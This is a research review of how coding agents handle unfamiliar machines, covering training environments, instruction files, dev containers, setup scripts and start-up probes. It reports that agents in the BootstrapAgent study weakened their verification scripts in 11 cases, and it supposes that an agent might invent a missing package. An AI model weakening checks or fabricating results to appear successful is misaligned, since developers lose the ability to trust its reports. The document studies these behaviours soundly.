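Developers can collect many environments that already differ, rather than alter one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, started with 899,741 GitHub repositories and built 32,325 container images. Their pipeline, TerminalTraj, generated about a million tasks for these images, with a test program for each task. The large model Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept the 50,733 sessions that passed.

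Training on the sessions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 5.0% to 35.3% on Terminal-Bench 1.0 and from 4.5% to 22.0% on version 2.0. The model that produced the sessions scored 37.5% and 23.9%, respectively. The smaller model could have improved this much by imitating a much stronger one, regardless of the number of images.

Wu and colleagues cite a comparison with SETA, a project with 400 environments, as part of their evidence that varied environments improved their model. Their model solved 45.0% of tasks within eight attempts, compared with 12.5% for SETA's. But the projects differ in more than the number of images. A direct test would compare a model trained on 10,000 sessions from 500 images with one trained on 10,000 sessions from 10,000 images, using the same kinds of task for both.

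Another of their experiments shows that the content of the environments matters. They trained on 10,000 sessions, including 1,000 from each of eight specialized areas, and then removed one area at a time. Without the sessions involving QEMU, a program that emulates a whole computer, scores fell by 9.7 and 8.7 points on the two versions of Terminal-Bench, a large drop for removing a tenth of the data. The cause could be lost practice with particular tools more than lost variety in machines.

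Collected images differ in ways that nobody thought to list, which addresses a weakness of hand-designed randomization in robotics. But every TerminalTraj session runs in a container with the Terminus 2 harness, which the main evaluation also uses, so a model could train on 32,000 images without encountering PowerShell or a password prompt.

Each collected image also comes with its own tasks. If every website task runs on one image and every database task on another, the model can guess from the request which machine it is on. Running the same task on several altered machines prevents this, so the agent has to inspect the machine. A training program could combine the two methods by collecting images first and then altering the path, tools and harness in each.

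### Learning hidden rules across several tasks

What an agent finds out about a laptop stays useful for later tasks, unlike what it finds out about a container that is deleted after one. If n tasks run on the same machine and an unchecked mismatch would cost L steps in each, a probe that costs c steps pays when

nmL > c.

With c = 1 and L = 8, the threshold for m falls from 12.5% for one task to about 3.1% for four, provided the agent keeps what it learns and would otherwise repeat the mistake.

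Chen and colleagues train models by having an agent solve several tasks in the same environment. After each task, the agent writes a short note that becomes part of the next prompt. They credit each task with its own reward averaged with those of later tasks, so exploration can earn reward even if it helps only on later tasks.

In the main small experiment, an agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes. It has four buttons, one for each direction, but the agent doesn't know which button is which, and the assignment changes with each environment. An agent with holes on three sides has a 75% chance of falling in on its first move, however well it reasons. Its best strategy over several tasks is to learn what the buttons do and write that down.

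Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on the first task from 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. The larger improvement on the fourth task suggests that the model learned both to play better and to use its notes. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to discover a hidden rule and reuse it, at least in a game where the model is told in the prompt that the rule is hidden.

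The evidence on terminals is much weaker. The researchers also tested the model in a simulated terminal with Linux, macOS and Windows machines, and its scores improved after training only on the grid game. However, the model did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on early ones, probably because the tasks had little to do with each other, and the researchers urge caution about the cause. The prompt also names the operating system, so the model doesn't have to discover it. The model may have improved because it used stated information better or planned better in general.

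### What controlled tests have covered

| Convention | Closest evidence from training | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | ToolRL-DR against the same recipe on clean examples | Full coding sessions |
| Tool-call and result format | The Qwen comparison with a fixed amount of data | Formats absent from training |
| Whole harness | KAT-Coder, MiniMax M2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, each trained on several | The same model trained in only one |
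| Missing tools and wrong versions | KAT-Coder's injected dependency faults | A version without the faults |
| Truncated or noisy output | KAT-Coder's injected output faults | A version without the faults |
| System image | TerminalTraj's 32,325 images | The same number of sessions from fewer images |
| Project path | None | Any comparison |
| Shell and operating system | A simulated terminal, for evaluation only | Training on several real systems |
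| Network limits | Timeouts and refused logins in ToolRL-DR, for evaluation only | Training with real network limits |

The controlled results therefore concern how the model calls tools. None of these projects isolates the effect of randomizing the path, shell, language version or network on a coding agent.

The missing experiment would train four versions of one model on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same amount of computing:

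| | One harness | Several harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Original container for each task** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Randomized machine for each task** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Each version would need at least three separate training runs, because two runs with identical settings can produce different models. With 2,000 tasks and eight attempts per task, one pass through the data would take 192,000 attempts across all twelve runs. This would be expensive, but a laboratory that already trains coding agents could do it, perhaps with a small model first.

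The researchers would then test every version in the original containers, on Linux machines with new paths and language versions, on native Windows, and in a harness that no version had used. Running each test with and without a description of the machine in the prompt would show whether randomization adds anything beyond what a few sentences of description provide. As in the proposed Windows comparison, each condition would need about 155 tasks to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

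One convention, such as network access, should stay fixed throughout training and vary only in the tests. If versions 3 and 4 also do better when that convention varies, they have probably learned a general habit of checking or recovering. They have probably just learned the conventions of more machines if they improve only on what varied in training.

Researchers should report success rates as well as the gap between familiar and unfamiliar machines, because the gap also shrinks when a model gets worse on familiar ones. They should also count how many times the model checks its environment before the first action that depends on the result. If the model has learned when to check, the count should fall when the prompt already describes the machine and rise before a command that can't be undone.

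## Tests of fixes that need no retraining

Only an organization that trains models can randomize the training environments. Developers who use a finished agent, and the makers of its harness, can instead describe the machine to the agent, prepare the machine so that the agent's assumptions hold, or have the agent or harness check the machine before work starts. Researchers have tested versions of all three approaches, but often on machines that already worked, where there was little to correct.

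### Describing the machine

Describing the machine in the prompt gives the agent correct facts in place of false assumptions. *Terminal-World* (2026), which builds practice environments for terminal agents, includes a prompt with a thorough description. It lists the operating system (Debian 13), the account (an ordinary user who needs `sudo` for administrator commands), the working directory (`/app`) and the versions of Python, Node.js, Java and several other tools.

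A harness runs on the machine, so it can write such a description automatically. Developers can also write a repository instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the prompt. These files typically contain an overview of the project, build and test commands, and coding conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

Everyone who copies the project gets the same AGENTS.md, so the file suits facts about the project better than facts about one computer. If a developer named Mara committed the line "the project is in `/home/mara/work/billing`", the path would be wrong on all her colleagues' computers. Claude Code reads private project notes from a separate file, CLAUDE.local.md.

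However, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that, by default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. If Mara creates a CLAUDE.local.md to record where her Python is, the agent stops receiving the project's AGENTS.md, including the test command, without warning her. She can change a setting so that Claude Code reads both.

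### Trials of instruction files

Three studies compared agents on the same tasks with and without an instruction file. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four pairings of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. They also compared the developers' own files with files that the agents generated. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, three times per setting. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, gave Codex 124 small changes to make and measured time and tokens but not correctness.

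| Study | File | Effect on success | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Written by developers | +2.4% on average | Up to 19% higher cost |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Generated by an agent | −2% on average | 23% higher cost on average |
| Khatri, Claude Code | Written for the project | 53.3% to 55.6% | Less time on one project |
| Khatri, Codex | Written for the project | 58.8% to 56.9% | Almost none |
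| Lulla and colleagues | Written for the project | Not measured | Median time 28.6% lower, median output tokens 16.6% lower |

All the differences in success could be due to chance, but Khatri's study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. He estimates that it would have detected a true effect of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

Agents did follow the files, so ignored instructions don't explain the lack of improvement. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. The Cursor users' agents, by contrast, kept ignoring a rule to use PowerShell. Using a named tool may be easier for a model than translating every command into another shell's syntax.

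The findings on effort conflict, even though both larger studies included GPT-5.2 models in Codex. Lulla and colleagues limited the tasks to 100 changed lines and chose files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. The two studies also measured different things. In Lulla and colleagues' study, median output tokens fell, but median total tokens rose by about 1%.

These trials provide little evidence about unfamiliar machines. Gloaguen and colleagues set up each environment before the agent started, and Khatri excluded tasks that needed outside services or credentials. In these setups, an agent has few false beliefs for a file to correct. Khatri examined attempts that narrowly failed and attributed the failures to programming mistakes rather than missing facts about the project.

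A more relevant result from Khatri involves opshin, a compiler whose instruction file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, the average was 2.44, and the time per attempt fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from only a few tasks, and Codex's times did not change. Still, it suggests that instruction files are most useful for facts that take a long time to discover, since an agent can only learn that a test suite is slow by running it.

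Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had agents rebuild five small libraries from an instruction file alone. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, and including all five did not reliably give better code. This may not apply to work on an existing project, which is quite different from rebuilding a library from nothing.

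The best evidence for describing the machine to the agent comes from *RepoLaunch*, which gives its agents written advice for each language and operating system. For C++ on Windows, the advice lists the installed tools, recommends a package manager and warns that newly installed packages often can't find each other. Without such advice, the number of projects built on Windows fell from 121 to 105 out of 200, and the number that went on to produce a usable benchmark task fell from 68 to 48. The advice covers how to use the tools as well as which ones are installed, so it probably gave agents skills they lacked along with correct beliefs about the machine.

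Project maintainers do most of the work because they have to write the instruction file and keep it accurate. Users pay to process the extra text in every session. An outdated file can also cause the agent to make a false assumption it would not otherwise have made.

### Preparing the machine

A development container is a container that a project defines for people to work in. The definition is usually in a file called `.devcontainer/devcontainer.json`, and editors such as Visual Studio Code can build the container from it. For `billing`, it could be as short as this:

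```
{
  "image": "python:3.12",
  "postCreateCommand": "pip install -r requirements-test.txt"
}
```

Inside this container, `python` runs version 3.12, and the shell is bash on Linux. The second line installs the test packages, but it would still fail on `acme-fixtures` unless Mara gave the container access to the company's package server. The agent's commands also have to run inside the container. If Mara starts the harness outside it, the agent will still use the laptop's Python.

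GitHub's Copilot cloud agent uses a different file, `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, in the project's `.github/workflows` folder. The agent gets a new machine for each task, and GitHub runs the steps in this file before the agent starts:

```
on: workflow_dispatch
jobs:
  copilot-setup-steps:
    runs-on: windows-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
      - uses: actions/setup-python@v5
        with:
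          python-version: "3.12"
      - run: pip install -r requirements-test.txt
```

The `runs-on` line selects Windows; `ubuntu-latest` would select Linux. Git Bash and WSL bring Linux tools to a Windows computer, whereas this option runs a Windows project's tests on Windows, where their results are meaningful. The agent still has to handle Windows paths and programs. If a setup step fails, GitHub skips the remaining steps and starts the agent anyway, so the machine may be only partly set up.

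*RepoLaunch* measured how much a prepared image helps. For C++ on Linux, for example, its agents start from a ready-made development container image from Microsoft. As the comparison of Linux and Windows builds showed, the system built fewer projects when it started from a bare operating system. The table adds the extra steps this took, and the effect of removing web search instead, on the same 152 Linux and 200 Windows tasks:

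| Version | Linux, built | Linux, average steps | Windows, built | Windows, average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.9% | 25.0 | 60.5% | 41.2 |
| Without the language-specific image | 67.1% | 31.1 | 46.0% | 58.6 |
| Without web search | 71.7% | 27.7 | 51.5% | 48.6 |

On both systems, removing the image lowered success more than removing web search did. If the runs are independent, the drops without the image are larger than chance would usually produce, while those without web search could be due to chance. These results contradict the researchers' statement elsewhere that the images only save steps and don't affect success.

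Even with the image, the agents still had to install each project's own packages. *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saved the results of that work too. Its agents explore a project once and write a setup script, a diagnostic script that changes nothing, and a verification script. The system accepts the scripts only if all three run successfully in a fresh container. It succeeded for 197 of 212 projects, compared with 179 for an earlier system.

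When Fu and colleagues kept the first draft of each script without running and repairing it, only about 57 projects worked. An agent's untested setup instructions are therefore likely to be wrong, whether they are in a script or in AGENTS.md.

When Claude Code later received the saved scripts, its median time to set up a project fell from 346 to 250 seconds, and its median token use fell by 20%. The paper's abstract gives somewhat different reductions, 22.3% for time and 25.9% for tokens. Creating the scripts took a median of 24.6 minutes per project, so it would take about 15 later setups to save that much time.

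Project maintainers again do much of the work. Fu and colleagues say that maintainers should review generated scripts before adopting them and update them as the project changes. In 11 cases, an agent weakened the verification while repairing its scripts, and a separate check caught it. Someone also pays for machine time whenever the setup runs.

### A start-up probe

An agent can check the machine instead of relying on a description. But a probe written for bash already assumes that bash is there, so the first command has to work in any common shell:

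`echo "$0 $PSHOME %OS%"`

Bash and zsh print their own names. PowerShell prints its installation folder, which also distinguishes version 5.1 from version 7. Cmd replaces `%OS%` with `Windows_NT`. On Linux or a Mac, the agent could then run the following as a single command:

```
pwd
git rev-parse --show-toplevel
git status --short | head -n 5
uname -sm
sed --version 2>/dev/null | head -n 1
for p in python python3; do
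  command -v "$p" && "$p" --version
done
python3 -m pytest --collect-only -q 2>&1 | tail -n 3
python3 -m pip --timeout 5 --retries 0 index versions pytest 2>&1 | tail -n 2
```

The `sed` line prints a version number for GNU `sed` and nothing for the Mac version. The pytest line lists the tests without running them, but it imports the project's code, so the agent should run it only on projects the user trusts. In PowerShell, `Get-Location`, `$PSVersionTable` and `Get-Command python` give the equivalent of the first few results.

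| Convention | What the probe settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File layout and paths | Where the agent is and where the repository starts | Which copy of the project Python imports |
| Shell and operating system | Both, and which kind of `sed` is installed | Whether the shell changes later |
| Test runner | Whether pytest starts and how many tests it finds | Whether the project needs a different runner |
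| Language version | Which versions `python` and `python3` start | Which version the project needs |
| Network access | Whether pip can reach its package server | Access to other hosts, and the cause of a failure |
| Tool output format | Nothing | Tool names and shortened output, which depend on the harness |

The probe therefore largely settles two of the six conventions, partly settles three and doesn't address the sixth. On Mara's laptop, its two commands would have replaced three failed ones: the `cd` to `/testbed`, the call to `python` and the first attempt to use pytest. It would not have revealed the problem with `acme-fixtures`, because pytest has to be installed before it can report a missing package. Saving one step is a small gain, consistent with the earlier arithmetic on probing for loud failures. The probe would help more if pytest were installed but found only four of the twelve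 tests.

A harness can run the probe itself and put the result in the first prompt. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automated search in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrote a harness for Terminal-Bench 2. Its first six changes lowered the score. The seventh, which added a snapshot of the machine, gave the best score up to that point. The snapshot lists the working directory, the installed languages and package managers, and the available memory. It saves the two to four turns that agents usually spend finding this information.

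The resulting harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the harness it was based on. The difference is one or two tasks out of 89, and the search used the same tasks as the final test, so some of the gain may be luck. The harness improved on seven tasks that needed specialized tools, such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries, and a snapshot should help most on tasks like these.

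The snapshot itself relies on a hardcoded environment convention, because it lists the contents of `/app`, where Terminal-Bench keeps its tasks. If the listing command fails, the harness continues without a warning. On Mara's laptop, that part of the snapshot would probably be empty.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, takes a similar approach. Its *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* describes a component that maps the working directory and nearby folders when the agent starts. LangChain's *Deep Agents* reports that harness changes raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%, but gives no separate figure for the map.

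The harness developers write the probe once, and users pay for a little extra text in each session. Maintainers don't have to do anything, so this is the easiest of the three remedies to apply to projects whose owners have never thought about coding agents.

### Stopping to report a problem

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested a prompt change for problems that need a person. The original prompt told a Codex-based agent to continue until it had completed the task. The new one told it to continue while it was confident, but if it met a problem or became unsure, to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action".

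In the experiment, "me" was a script that replied with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the description of the environment, but gave no help with the problem. The new prompt still raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark. Costs rose by 2–52% on the games and 7–40% on the mazes, so the extra computation may explain some of the improvement.

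On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark closest to coding work, the results were mixed:

| Model and reasoning effort | Original prompt | Stop-and-report prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 79.40% | 80.34% | +0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 82.77% | 83.71% | +0.94 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, extra high | 84.27% | 86.52% | +2.25 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum | 86.89% | 85.39% | −1.50 |

One task is worth 1.12 points, so these changes range from about one task fewer to two more.

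Rodionov didn't vary the machine, and nobody answered the agent's reports. If the agent told Mara that it couldn't find `acme-fixtures` on her laptop, she could install the package from the company's server. Rodionov's script would instead have sent the agent back to a task it couldn't complete, and the agent might then have invented the missing package. The experiment therefore doesn't measure this prompt's main potential benefit, which is that a developer can fix the problem the agent reports.

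The prompt also can't help when the agent doesn't detect the mismatch. An agent that is testing the wrong copy of a project, for example, has no reason to stop and ask. When the agent does stop, the user has to spend time and attention on a reply, and in an unattended run there may be nobody to give one.

Another of Rodionov's experiments suggests that having the harness run a check works better than asking the model to remember it. The description of the ARC-AGI-3 games already told the agent to restart after losing and at no other time. When a script took over the restarts, average scores rose for all four combinations of model and effort, in one case from 34.9% to 45.9%. Cost nearly tripled in that case, so extra computation could again explain part of the gain.

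### Does preparation hide the weakness?

One objection to preparing every machine is that the agent still relies on its hardcoded conventions. These cause trouble again when a setup step fails, the setup file is out of date, or the agent works on an unprepared machine. Preparation also makes the weakness harder to see. A company that runs its agents only in its own containers can learn almost nothing from their success rate about how they would do on a new employee's laptop.

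The reply is that people need reproducible environments too. Epoch AI's engineer lost most of a day to an old version of pip, and a new colleague of Mara's would run into the same missing packages as the agent. Development containers were useful before coding agents were common. In 2020, Valstar, Griswold and Porter reported on using them to standardize students' environments. If developers and the CI server share one container definition, they also avoid some of the differences that make code work on one machine and fail on another.

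The reply is more convincing for everyday work, and preparing a project once takes less work than repeating the setup, as it does in training. A team can judge a change by whether it would keep it after it stopped using agents. It would keep a tested setup script, but not a link from `/testbed` to the real project folder that was added only because the agent keeps looking there.

The objection is stronger when a team is evaluating an agent. The team can measure how much the agent depends on preparation by running the same tasks with and without the setup file, then grading every change on a complete machine. The same experiment could also test an instruction file and a start-up probe, to compare the three remedies directly, a comparison missing from these studies.
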